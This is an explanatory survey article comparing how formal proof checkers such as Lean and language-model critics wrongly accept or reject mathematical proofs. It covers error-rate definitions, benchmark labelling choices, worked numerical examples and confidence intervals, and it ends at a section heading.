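# False acceptance and false rejection of mathematical proofs by formal proof checkers and by language-model critics

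## What proof checkers and model critics do, and the errors each can make

A mathematical proof derives a claim from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, but readers sometimes miss errors. A theorem of Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky on ∞-groupoids and homotopy types stood for about nine years until Carlos Simpson refuted it in 1998, and Terence Tao found a mistake in one of his own 2023 papers while translating it into a formal language. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale et al., 2025) cites both cases as reasons to want something more reliable than a careful referee.

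Two kinds of software now do part of this reading. A proof checker is a program that mechanically verifies each inference of a proof written in a formal language, a notation so strict that no step needs interpretation. Most current work with language models uses the checker Lean; Isabelle and Rocq are older checkers. A model critic is a language model that reads a proof in ordinary prose and returns a judgment on it. Many papers call it a judge, a grader or a verifier.

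A proof checker can only check proofs written in a formal language, so a person or a model must first translate an informal proof into that language. This translation is called formalization, or autoformalization when a model does it. The formal route is the whole path from the informal proof to the checker's verdict, and most of its errors arise before the checker runs.

### The formal route, on one small theorem

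Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The prose proof is short. Let $m$ and $n$ be even. Then $m = 2k$ and $n = 2l$ for some whole numbers $k$ and $l$, so $m + n = 2k + 2l = 2(k + l)$, which is even. In Lean the definition, the claim and the proof can look like this, adapted from the Lean tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
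    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨l, hl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨k + l, by rw [hk, hl, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line of the formal statement defines $n$ as even if $n = 2k$ for some $k$. The next two lines state the theorem and name its two assumptions `hm` and `hn`. Even here the translator has made choices. One was to use `Nat`, the type of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so a reader who meant the integers gets a narrower theorem that doesn't cover $-4 + 6$. Another was the definition of "even". Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, defines an even element as one of the form $r + r$, and a note that LeanSearch (a search engine for the library) reproduces mentions an older definition of the form $2c$. The two definitions agree for whole numbers, but in general someone has to check that definitions agree.

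**Elaboration.** Lean then parses the text and elaborates it, rewriting the user's notation into a simpler core language and filling in what the user left out. For instance, it works out that `+` here means addition of natural numbers. In the core language, every proposition is a type and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking its type. A meaningless statement such as `IsEven (m = n)` fails at this stage because an equation is not a number. But given a sensible definition of "odd", the false statement that the sum of two even numbers is odd still elaborates.

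**Proof search.** A person or program must now supply a proof. Lean users mostly write tactics, commands that turn the current goal into simpler ones. The goal in the example is `IsEven (m + n)`. The first `obtain` uses the assumption about $m$ to get $k$ with $m = 2k$, and the second uses the one about $n$ to get $l$ with $n = 2l$. The last line offers $k + l$ as the required number, which leaves the equation $m + n = 2(k + l)$, and `rw` proves it by substituting for $m$ and $n$ and multiplying out. According to Jana and colleagues, automated provers either predict one tactic at a time and search a tree of possible continuations, or write the whole proof at once. For a fact this basic, searching the library is enough. ZIB (2024), a Berlin research institute, uses the same theorem in its tutorial with Mathlib's own definition of parity, and Lean's `exact?` command looks for an existing lemma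 that finishes such a goal.

Each Lean tactic produces a piece of a proof term, which is a complete proof in Lean's core language. The kernel, a small program at the center of Lean, checks that term against the rules of the logic. According to the introduction to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not endanger soundness, because a bad term fails the kernel's check. The kernel does no searching and, according to the manual, does not perform unification (the matching of patterns to expressions that elaboration relies on). The official kernel is written in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself, so developers can compare their results.

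### What the kernel's acceptance promises

A kernel is sound if it accepts only terms that are proofs. Let $E$ be the definitions, theorems and axioms in force, $S$ the formal statement and $p$ the proof term. If a sound kernel accepts $p$ as a proof of $S$, then $S$ follows from $E$. Soundness does not guarantee that $S$ matches the prose statement it is meant to formalize.

Lean has three built-in axioms that its developers describe as consistent, and users can add their own, including false ones. A placeholder called `sorry` lets a file go through with a hole in a proof, and the editor shows check marks beside a finished theorem even when a lemma it uses contains such a hole. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals both added axioms and uses of `sorry`. In their guide to validating proofs, the Lean developers distinguish honest proof attempts from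 malicious ones and class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these they recommend a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, an independent checker, or both, and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one. Anyone relying on the result must still trust the logic, the tool and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement, and must assume that the checkers used don't all share a bug.

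The last of these concerns faithfulness, which is whether the formal text means the same thing as the informal text. Suppose a translator reverses the definition above and writes `∃ k, k = 2 * n`. Every number now counts as even, since $k$ can simply be $2n$. The theorem still elaborates, a prover finishes it in one line, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the result has nothing to do with evenness. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. In a minimal example from the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), Yakov Pechersky proves $3 = 4$ from the hypothesis $1 = 2$. The proof's list of axioms is empty because a false hypothesis is not an axiom.

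A kernel cannot detect that a formal statement misrepresents the original problem, so pipelines add a separate check. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, have a language model compare each elaborated statement with the original problem before proof search, and reject statements that drop a hypothesis, alter a constant or add an assumption that makes the problem trivial. They call the result a "soft certificate": Lean checks the proof of the formal statement, but the proof's relevance to the original problem depends on the language model's judgment. Jana and colleagues use Lean for part of this check, searching for proofs that two statements imply each other. This test needs care because any two proved theorems imply each other, even if they are unrelated.

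A faithful statement still leaves the prose proof unexamined. Consider a student who argues as follows:

1. Let $m$ and $n$ be even.
2. Then $m = 2k$ and $n = 2k$ for some whole number $k$.
3. So $m + n = 4k$.
4. Since $4k = 2(2k)$, the sum is even.

The student used $k$ twice, so the argument covers only the case $m = n$. The theorem is still true, so a prover will find a proof of it and the kernel will accept that proof. Anyone who takes this as confirmation of the student's argument has accepted a flawed proof. This can happen whenever the prover treats the prose as a hint, as in the pipeline of Leang and colleagues, where the prose serves as a plan. To avoid this error, the *LeanPRM* (2026) benchmark counts a proof as correct only if its Lean code compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the prose steps match the formal ones.

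Failing to prove a statement also does not disprove it. Refuting a formal statement requires a proof of its negation, which for "the sum of two even numbers is always odd" takes one counterexample, $0 + 0 = 0$. Without a proof or a disproof, the outcome is unresolved. The claim may be false, the argument may be right but the Lean code wrong, or the prover may have run out of attempts. The statement may also have neither a proof nor a disproof from the given axioms, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows is true of some statements. Lean's error message is not enough to determine which of these happened. Leang and colleagues give each failed attempt to a second model, which decides whether to repair the Lean code or redo the mathematics. In their example, a competition problem, the error was in the mathematics, and the first solution had $\pi^7$ where the answer was $\pi^6$.

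### What a model critic receives and returns

A language-model critic can read a proof without having it translated into a formal language. It receives the problem, the proof, often already divided into numbered steps, and instructions on how strict to be. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical computer science, instructs its critic to tolerate omissions such as "simple algebra" and to reject critical gaps. The critic returns a single verdict, correct or incorrect.

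Other critics must label every step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on this task and on a variant in which the critic names only the first wrong step, or returns $-1$ if it finds none. It counts a step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, so the correct labels for the student's four steps are right, wrong, wrong, wrong. One wrong step makes the whole proof wrong. A critic's step labels can contradict its overall verdict, and *LeanPRM* gives no reward to such outputs when training its critic.

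A critic's most informative output is a written objection. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for a verdict with a rationale and compare both with an expert's analysis. Their experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation, because the first error in a proof is often not the fatal one. The student's second $k$ shows how hard that line can be to draw. One grader will see a careless choice of letter, and another will see a proof of a special case. Kong and colleagues score the verdict alone and the verdict with its reasons separately, because a critic can reject a flawed proof for a reason unrelated to the flaw.

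A critic has no equivalent of soundness. Its verdict is the output of a trained model, and a second pass, meaning another independent reading of the same proof, may reverse it. For this reason, *TCS-BENCH* uses four passes and accepts a proof only if at least three approve it. But a critic reads the argument itself, so a good one will reject the student's proof. The formal route cannot do this when it is used as a test of the theorem.

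### False acceptance and false rejection

Suppose that somebody trustworthy has sorted a collection of proofs into valid and flawed. Any method of checking them then has two error rates:

$$\text{false acceptance rate (FAR)} = \frac{\text{flawed proofs accepted}}{\text{all flawed proofs}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate (FRR)} = \frac{\text{valid proofs rejected}}{\text{all valid proofs}}$$

The two rates have different denominators and do not necessarily rise and fall together. For example, a critic that accepts every proof has an FRR of 0% and an FAR of 100%.

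Most papers report the complements. The true positive rate (TPR), in the convention of Pandit and colleagues, is the share of valid proofs accepted, $1 - \text{FRR}$. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed proofs rejected, $1 - \text{FAR}$. To get one number out of the two, they and *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) use balanced F1, the harmonic mean:

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}$$

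Pandit and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the plain average of TPR and TNR. Balanced F1, their harmonic mean, penalizes a gap between the two rates more heavily. A critic that accepts every proof has a balanced accuracy of 50% but a balanced F1 of zero. A critic with an FRR of 10% and an FAR of 20% has a balanced F1 of about 85%. Exchanging the two rates gives the same score, although the critic then accepts half as many flawed proofs, so balanced F1 can't replace the separate error rates.

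Precision answers the question that a user of the method usually has: of the proofs it accepted, how many are valid? It depends on the supply of proofs as well as on the method. If a share $v$ of the incoming proofs is valid, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{v\,(1 - \text{FRR})}{v\,(1 - \text{FRR}) + (1 - v)\,\text{FAR}}$$

Precision, the share of accepted proofs that are valid, depends on the proportion of valid proofs submitted as well as on the critic's error rates. For the critic with an FRR of 10% and an FAR of 20%, precision is about 82% if half the submitted proofs are valid, but 33% if only one in ten is. Recall is the same as TPR. Ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it differs from balanced F1.

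Because the formal route can leave a case unresolved, it also needs a measure of coverage, the share of cases on which it reaches a verdict, whether proof or disproof. An unresolved valid proof has not been rejected, but a user who discards everything Lean has not certified is in effect rejecting it, and the false rejection rate (FRR) then includes all such cases. The FRR of a formal method is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts unresolved valid proofs as rejections.

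### The positive class

"False positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Pandit and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* all treat a valid proof as the positive case, so a false positive is a flawed proof that was accepted. *FaithSieve* (2026) treats an incorrect proof as the positive case, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does the same, defining a positive as a proof with at least one incorrect step. In both, a false positive is a valid proof that was rejected. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) applies this second meaning to single steps. Its critic marks each step open, verified or flawed, then re-examines every step marked flawed to avoid "false positives", meaning pedantic rejections.

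| Term in a paper | If "valid" is positive | If "flawed" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | flawed proof accepted | valid proof rejected |
| False negative | valid proof rejected | flawed proof accepted |
| True positive rate, recall | 1 − FRR | 1 − FAR |
| True negative rate | 1 − FAR | 1 − FRR |
| Precision | share of accepted proofs that are valid | share of rejected proofs that are flawed |
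| Balanced F1 | same value | same value |

The two conventions are easy to confuse. *FaithSieve* lists 33 false positives for a direct reading by GPT-5.4 of 350 olympiad proofs, 153 of them correct. These are valid proofs that the model rejected, an FRR of 21.6%, but a reader who came from *Hard2Verify* would take them for flawed proofs that it accepted. "Coverage" also has a second meaning: in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* it is the share of proofs in which the critic found every known error. "Acceptance" and "rejection" describe what happened to the proof under either convention, so the following sections use those terms for error rates, whatever the original paper called them.

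## Setting up a fair measurement

To measure either error rate, someone must first sort the proofs into valid and flawed. That person must decide what to judge, how strictly to judge it, and whose judgment to trust. Changing any of these decisions can change a method's measured error rates even if the method behaves the same.

### The unit

Lean's acceptance of the theorem behind the student's flawed proof from the previous section is correct if we are judging the theorem, but a false acceptance if we are judging the student's proof. A claim that the formal route makes no false acceptances therefore means little unless its author says which of the two they are judging.

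A final answer is the easiest unit to check because a program can compare it with the known answer. But Pandit and colleagues point out that models can reach correct answers by wrong reasoning. In their benchmark, 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended problems, where a matching answer would show little about whether the reasoning is sound.

Most work on proofs uses either the whole proof or the single step as its unit of measurement. When one wrong step makes the whole proof wrong, a rule that *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) also adopts, the two units can give very different results for the same proofs. Over half of the steps that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for Pandit and colleagues' benchmark are correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions are correct throughout.

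A critic's errors on single steps also compound over a proof. Suppose that a critic wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. It then accepts a valid ten-step proof with probability $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, so a 2% false rejection rate on steps becomes about 18% on proofs. On flawed proofs, wrongly flagging a correct step makes the right verdict more likely, because a critic that flags the wrong step still rejects the proof. This may be why GPT-5's balanced accuracy in the tests of Pandit and colleagues is 86.5% on steps and 89.7% on whole proofs, but only 70.6% when it has to name the first wrong step. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures are 83.4%, 85.7% and 52.5%.

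Some papers use a still larger unit, a model's average grade over many problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The two sets of average grades correlate at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. This is good evidence that the grader can rank models, but weaker evidence that it grades individual proofs correctly, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The paper reports that the grader made errors in both directions, sometimes missing high-level logical errors and sometimes marking down correct but unconventional solutions.

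### The standard

Every written proof leaves something out, so a grader needs a rule for when an omission counts as an error. The hard case is a step that is true but unjustified.

Pandit and colleagues give no credit to a step of the form "X follows from Y" if the proof has not adequately justified Y. ProcessBench, an older benchmark of step-by-step solutions, counts a missing justification only when it affects the validity of the solution. The labels in *LeanPRM* can be harsher. In one example, a proof asserts without argument that conjugating $x$ by $y$ leaves $x$ unchanged, and both that step and the next are labeled incorrect. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a benchmark for finding errors in preprints. The benchmark counts claims that are incomplete or unsupported as written, but not routine omitted algebra. Of its 717 listed defects, 224 are overclaims,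 meaning statements that go beyond what the paper shows. A benchmark that counted only false statements might miss many of these.

A fair measurement also needs a rule for the steps after an error. The student's proof has three wrong steps by the labeling of Pandit and colleagues, but only one if steps that inherit the mistake don't count. Under that narrower count, a critic that flags only the second step has found every error instead of a third of them. PRMBench, a benchmark built by adding errors to correct solutions, marks only the erroneous steps themselves by default. *LeanPRM* tells its critics to mark everything after the first error, so on PRMBench it scores them on finding the first error.

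The critic's instructions should also match the labels. In *Right Is Not Enough*, the dataset counts calculation errors as flaws, but the critic's prompt excludes them on the grounds that other software can often catch them. If a critic follows this prompt and accepts a proof whose only flaw is an arithmetic slip, the result may be recorded as a false acceptance.

Competition graders give partial credit, so computing an error rate from their grades requires a cutoff. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), two evaluators independently graded each solution to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) out of seven points. If only full marks count as correct, a proof that lost one point for a missing remark is counted as incorrect, just as a blank page would be.

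### The source of the labels

**Expert graders** can judge unusual arguments and explain their objections, but grading takes them a long time. Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of work on 200 solutions, or more than two and a half hours each. Experts also disagree. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites about 90.4% agreement between human graders on a correct-or-incorrect verdict. If the labels come from a single grader, some of a method's apparent errors are probably the grader's.

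One remedy is to keep only the cases on which experts agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* does this with referee reports on 39 attempts by AI systems to prove research-level results. It drops one system's error-ridden attempts and every remaining attempt on which the referees disagreed, which leaves 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the borderline proofs, which are probably the hardest for critics to judge. Selection can also make a set harder than usual, as when Kong and colleagues collected expert labels for proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts had disagreed.

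**Errors that authors later corrected** are natural errors in real papers, and finding them costs less than hiring referees. *K2-Horizon* takes most of its defects, spread over 200 preprints, from corrections in later versions, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* builds a similar set from authors' revision notes. However, nobody has certified the rest of each paper, so when a critic reports an unlisted error, it may be a false alarm or something the author missed. *K2-Horizon* therefore does not penalize extra reports. Its scores measure how many known errors a critic finds, not how often it objects to sound mathematics, so a critic that objected to every line would score very well.

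A checker's own output is easy to obtain and exact about the formal text. If it is used to label the prose proof, it is biased toward "flawed", because a Lean step can fail even when the mathematics behind it is sound.

**Errors injected into good proofs** offer the most control, because whoever builds the set knows where each error is. But Pandit and colleagues warn that injected errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that one specialized model accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses on sets with artificially corrupted negatives, while rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. The survey's other figures generally lean toward acceptance, including 33.6% false acceptance for a language model on ordinary competition problems. The models and test sets both differ, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of corruption,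 but it is a reason not to assume the 2.0% would hold for natural errors.

The valid and flawed proofs should also come from the same kind of writer. In one test set in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), the valid proofs are official Putnam competition solutions, and frontier models wrote the flawed ones. A critic could score well on this set by recognizing the style of an official solution, without checking any mathematics.

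### Trojan-Bench(H), a set of injected errors

Ospanov and colleagues built Trojan-Bench(H) from the six problems of USAMO 2025. They started with a correct reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, and matched parts of the solution to the points in the scheme. They then drew a target grade between 0 and 7 at random and introduced errors that would lose the corresponding points. An error in a fundamental step loses more points because later points depend on it. In Problem 1, for example, a solver has to work with the base-$2n$ representation of a number, and a gap there undermines most of what follows.

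The resulting set has 48 solutions, each with a grade and a written justification. A tally of the injected errors has 77 entries, including 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors and 8 computational slips. Six entries are for incomplete justification, where the argument is technically correct but does not explain every condition. These also lose points, so the grading is strict about steps that are true but unjustified.

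Two annotators graded the solutions independently. Ospanov and colleagues measure agreement mainly by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size and corrects for chance. If $O_{ij}$ is the observed number of solutions that got grade $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, then

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{49}.$$

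The annotators' agreement score was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They gave identical grades to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. That is respectable for an eight-level scale, but 27% of the pairs of grades differ by exactly one point, and if only full marks count as a pass, annotators who give a solution a 6 and a 7 disagree on whether it passes.

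The model graders did worse. Even when they received the reference solution and the marking scheme, and read each candidate solution 16 times, none reached a QWK of 0.70, a threshold that Ospanov and colleagues take from educational testing. When they received only the problem and the candidate solution, the best QWK was 0.53.

Both models graded too generously with the marking scheme and too harshly without it. By majority vote over 16 readings, GPT-5 overgraded by an average of 0.98 points with the scheme and undergraded by 0.56 without it. For Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 2.15 and 1.00. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the scheme acts as an anchor, especially for smaller models, which tend to award most of the points on each line. Because each model's leniency changed with the setting, a published error rate applies only to the combination of model, prompt and reference material that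 was tested.

Every solution in the set was derived from a reference solution, so a critic that has the reference can look for the place where the two diverge. This would not work on a proof that takes another route, and the set contains no unconventional valid proofs that a critic might wrongly reject. Six tally entries record no error, which suggests that the set has only about six intact proofs on which to measure false rejection. The errors were made by people who knew what graders look for. When Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 inject the errors instead, again into 48 USAMO 2025 solutions, the graders' QWK was 0.07 higher on average, so the score depends partly on who injects the errors.

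### A worked example, with unresolved cases

In this invented example, trusted experts have sorted 200 proofs into 120 valid and 80 flawed, and the formal route and a critic each examine all of them.

| Outcome | 120 valid proofs | 80 flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal route accepts | 70 | 4 |
| Formal route refutes the statement | 2 | 16 |
| Formal route leaves it unresolved | 48 | 60 |
| Critic accepts | 101 | 22 |
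| Critic rejects | 19 | 58 |

The two valid proofs with refuted statements are translation errors: the formal statement was false although the original theorem was true.

If every proof that the formal route fails to accept counts as rejected, its FRR is 50/120 (41.7%), its FAR is 4/80 (5%) and its precision is 70/74 (94.6%). The critic has an FRR of 19/120 (15.8%), an FAR of 22/80 (27.5%) and a precision of 101/123 (82.1%). It therefore rejects far fewer valid proofs than the formal route but accepts more than five times as many flawed ones.

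If we instead treat unresolved cases as no verdict and leave them out, the formal route covers 92 of 200 cases, or 46%. Among those 92, its FRR falls to 2/72, or 2.8%, but its FAR rises to 4/20, or 20%, because most of the flawed proofs it did not accept were unresolved rather than refuted. Precision is 94.6% under both treatments because it depends only on accepted proofs.

Leaving out unresolved proofs is reasonable if a mathematician reads them next, because the formal route has then only passed them on, and coverage measures how much reading it saved. Leaving them out is misleading if a training pipeline discards them. An evaluation that reports all three outcomes separately for valid and flawed proofs lets readers compute whichever rates they need.

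Critics can also fail to give a verdict. *LeanPRM* counts a critic's unreadable response as wrong, excludes 13 proofs from one benchmark because they exceed the context length, and drops one unusable answer from an audit of 100 proofs. Each choice is defensible, but a critic that often produces unreadable output would look much better if those responses were dropped than if they were counted as wrong.

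A stricter standard for valid proofs can change a critic's measured error rates even when its verdicts stay the same. In the same invented example, suppose that 12 of the 120 valid proofs contain a true but unjustified step, and that the critic accepted 10 of those 12. If the stricter standard counts all 12 as flawed, there are 108 valid proofs and 92 flawed ones. The critic's FRR falls slightly, from 15.8% to 15.7%, but its FAR rises from 27.5% to 32/92, or 34.8%.

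### Why precision does not carry over to a harder set

Suppose the same two methods, with the same error rates, examine 200 proofs of harder theorems, of which only 20 are valid. The formal route accepts about 11.7 valid proofs (58.3% of 20) and 9 flawed ones (5% of 180), so its precision is about 56%. The critic accepts about 16.8 valid proofs and 49.5 flawed ones, so its precision is about 25%. Precision drops only because a smaller share of the proofs is valid.

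Writing the calculation with odds makes it easy to redo for any set. The odds that an accepted proof is valid are the odds before checking multiplied by a factor that belongs to the method:

$$\frac{\text{valid accepted}}{\text{flawed accepted}} = \frac{\text{valid}}{\text{flawed}} \times \frac{1 - \text{FRR}}{\text{FAR}}$$

Acceptance by the formal route multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by about 11.7, and acceptance by the critic multiplies them by about 3.1. The original set had 120 valid proofs and 80 invalid ones, so formal acceptance raises the odds from 1.5 to 17.5 (70 valid proofs accepted to 4 invalid ones). In the harder set the odds start at 1 to 9, and formal acceptance raises them to about 1.3. A reader who knows both error rates can therefore estimate precision on a new set, but a published precision is enough only if the paper also gives the share of valid proofs.

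The share of correct proofs varies widely between datasets. Half the proofs in the benchmark that accompanies *LeanPRM* are correct, compared with about 30% in IMO-GradingBench, a set of graded olympiad solutions. Among the Claude Sonnet 4 solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected, 4 in 72 are correct. At that rate, the hypothetical critic's precision would be about 15%.

Even the 56% and 25% are probably optimistic, because they are calculated as if error rates stay the same on harder material. One model that Pandit and colleagues tested on finding the first error scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on their own, harder benchmark. Flawed proofs of hard theorems may be more plausible, and Lean may resolve fewer of the valid proofs.

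The name of a rate can hide this problem. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) has a model write small programs that check proposed counterexamples to false theorems. In an audit, 2 of 101 accepted counterexamples were invalid, and the paper calls this a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%. By the definitions used here, it is one minus precision, because the denominator is everything accepted. The audit also found that 74 of 76 rejected counterexamples were invalid. The sample therefore had 76 invalid counterexamples, 2 accepted and 74 rejected, which gives an FAR of 2/76, or 2.6%, provided that the sample has the same mix of accepted and rejected items as the full output. The two figures are close because the sample has fairly similar numbers of valid and invalid counterexamples. They would not be close if there were nine invalid candidates for every valid one.

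### Confidence intervals for small samples

A rate from a small sample needs an interval around it. The usual textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly when the rate is near 0 or 1, which is where good methods should be. The Wilson interval behaves better. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

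For the formal route's FAR in the invented example, $\hat p = 0.05$ and $n = 80$. The center of the interval is $(0.05 + 0.024)/1.048 \approx 0.071$ and the half-width is about 0.051, so the interval runs from 2.0% to 12.2%. The critic's FAR of 27.5% has an interval from 18.9% to 38.1%. These intervals do not overlap, so 80 flawed proofs are enough to distinguish the methods, but not to determine whether the formal route's true rate is nearer 2% or 12%.

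The $n$ in the formula is the denominator of the rate, not the size of the benchmark. For an FRR, $n$ is the number of valid proofs, which is only 20 in the harder set of 200. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* keeps three correct proofs from its referee reports, so a critic that accepted all three would have an observed FRR of zero and an interval reaching up to 56%.

Perfect scores need the same caution. For *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theoretical computer science, an author reviewed 10 proofs that a model critic had accepted and found all 10 correct. The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives zero width at 100%, but the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%, so more than a quarter of accepted proofs could still be wrong. Because the author reviewed only accepted proofs, the result measures the critic's precision, not how many valid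 proofs it rejected.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The 1,860 labeled steps of Pandit and colleagues come from 200 solutions to 80 problems, and a critic that misunderstands a problem is likely to misjudge many steps, so an interval computed with $n = 1{,}860$ would be too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole problems with replacement many times, recompute the rate each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. With only six problems, as in Trojan-Bench(H), this interval is also rough. Neither kind of interval corrects for wrong labels. If 4 of the 80 "flawed" proofs in the invented example were really valid, and the formal route had accepted exactly those 4, its true FAR on the set would be zero.

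## Correct arguments that the formal route rejects

In the invented example, the formal route failed to accept 50 of 120 valid proofs. Real systems also fail to accept valid proofs, and this can happen at any stage from the written proof to the kernel's check. A correct argument usually fails because nobody built the right proof term for the right statement, and rarely because of an error in the kernel.

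### Losses at each stage

Lean can't check even a correct proof until the theorem has been stated in Lean, and some theorems can't yet be stated there without a lot of preliminary work. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems in 13 areas. They wrote Lean statements for 298 and set the other 23 aside because of gaps in Mathlib. One candidate problem comes from Riemannian geometry, the study of curved spaces. It compares balls in a space whose curvature has a lower bound with balls in a model space of constant curvature. If one ball has exactly the volume of its counterpart, then the curvature inside that ball is constant. Stating this in Lean requires definitions of two kinds of curvature, geodesic balls, volume and the model spaces, and Mathlib lacked many of them. It also lacked the Bishop–Gromov inequality, on which a standard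 proof relies.

Even when a statement can be translated, the translation may fail the faithfulness check. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examines 54 translations that compiled but that the evaluation rejected as unfaithful. For 4 of them, Lean proved that the rejected translation was equivalent to one that human reviewers had accepted for the same theorem. Equivalence shows only that two statements are true under the same conditions, so some of those rejections may still have been right. In another case, the original statement was false as written. The reviewers accepted a literal translation, while the rejected one added a missing assumption that something is nonempty. That rejection is strictly correct, but the prover would then receive a false statement along with any argument that took the assumption for granted.

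The next stage is elaboration, where small notation errors can make Lean reject a sound step. One *MathAdv* problem concerns an element $x$ of a cyclic group of order 15. Exactly two of $x^3$, $x^5$ and $x^9$ are equal, and the task is to prove that $x^{13}$ has order 3. The proof needs the fact that $x^{15} = 1$. GPT-5.4 found the right library lemma and wrote `pow_card_eq_one x`, but Lean infers $x$ in this lemma, so the extra argument caused an error. Models also cited nonexistent lemmas with plausible names.

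Compiler feedback fixes some of this. When Yuan and colleagues returned Lean's error messages to the model for up to three turns, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 9.1% to 13.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 5.0% to 7.5%. The feedback mostly fixed local syntax and elaboration errors, after which attempts tended to fail on unproved goals and misapplied theorems. Models are unreliable judges of whether code compiles. Yuan and colleagues showed four models a set of "junk theorems", odd-looking Lean snippets that all compile, and asked whether they would compile. GPT-5.5 answered correctly 58% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 4%, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro explained the snippets' meaning almost perfectly. A pipeline that relied on a model's judgment to filter Lean code could therefore discard a lot of working code.

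Even when everything elaborates, a step that takes one line of prose may be too large for the chosen tactic. Later in the cyclic-group problem, the order of $x$ divides 3 and is not 1, so it must be 3. Stripped of the group theory, GPT-5.4's version of this step is:

```
example (d : Nat) (h : d ∣ 3) (h1 : d ≠ 1) : d = 3 := by
  omega
```

The step is sound, but the proof fails. The tactic `omega` handles linear arithmetic, meaning sums, comparisons and multiplication by fixed numbers. It could use the fact that 3 divides $d$, because that makes $d$ a multiple of a fixed number. Here the unknown is the divisor, so the hypothesis says that $d \cdot k = 3$ for some $k$, which multiplies two unknowns. The proof goes through once someone supplies what a human reader adds without noticing, namely that 3 is prime and so has no divisors except 1 and 3:

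```
example (d : Nat) (h : d ∣ 3) (h1 : d ≠ 1) : d = 3 :=
  ((Nat.dvd_prime Nat.prime_three).mp h).resolve_left h1
```

GPT-5.4's attempt at this problem also had a mathematical gap. In the case $x^3 = x^5$, it derived $x^2 = 1$ but needed $x^3 = 1$ for its plan, and it left the goal unproved. A failed Lean file can therefore contain notation errors, badly chosen tactics and real gaps at once.

Finally, the search can run out of time. Some models in *MathAdv* used up their budget in loops. For example, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model trained to write Lean proofs, repeatedly applied `Eq.symm`, which swaps the two sides of an equation, without making progress. Doubling the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 32 raised the share of problems GPT-5.4 proved from 9.1% to 10.6%. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.4 with up to ten minutes per problem, proved 21 problems that the model had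 failed to prove without it.

The best system in the main comparison, Goedel-Prover-V2, proved 21.9% of the theorems. The wording also mattered. When experts rewrote 30 problems in an equivalent form, it solved six only in the original form and none only in the rewritten form. These figures are not false rejection rates, because the provers had to find their own proofs instead of translating valid ones, and stronger models would do better. But any system that relies on proof search has the same limit, which reduces coverage when a system uses Lean to choose between candidate answers.

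### LeanTutor: every error is the student's

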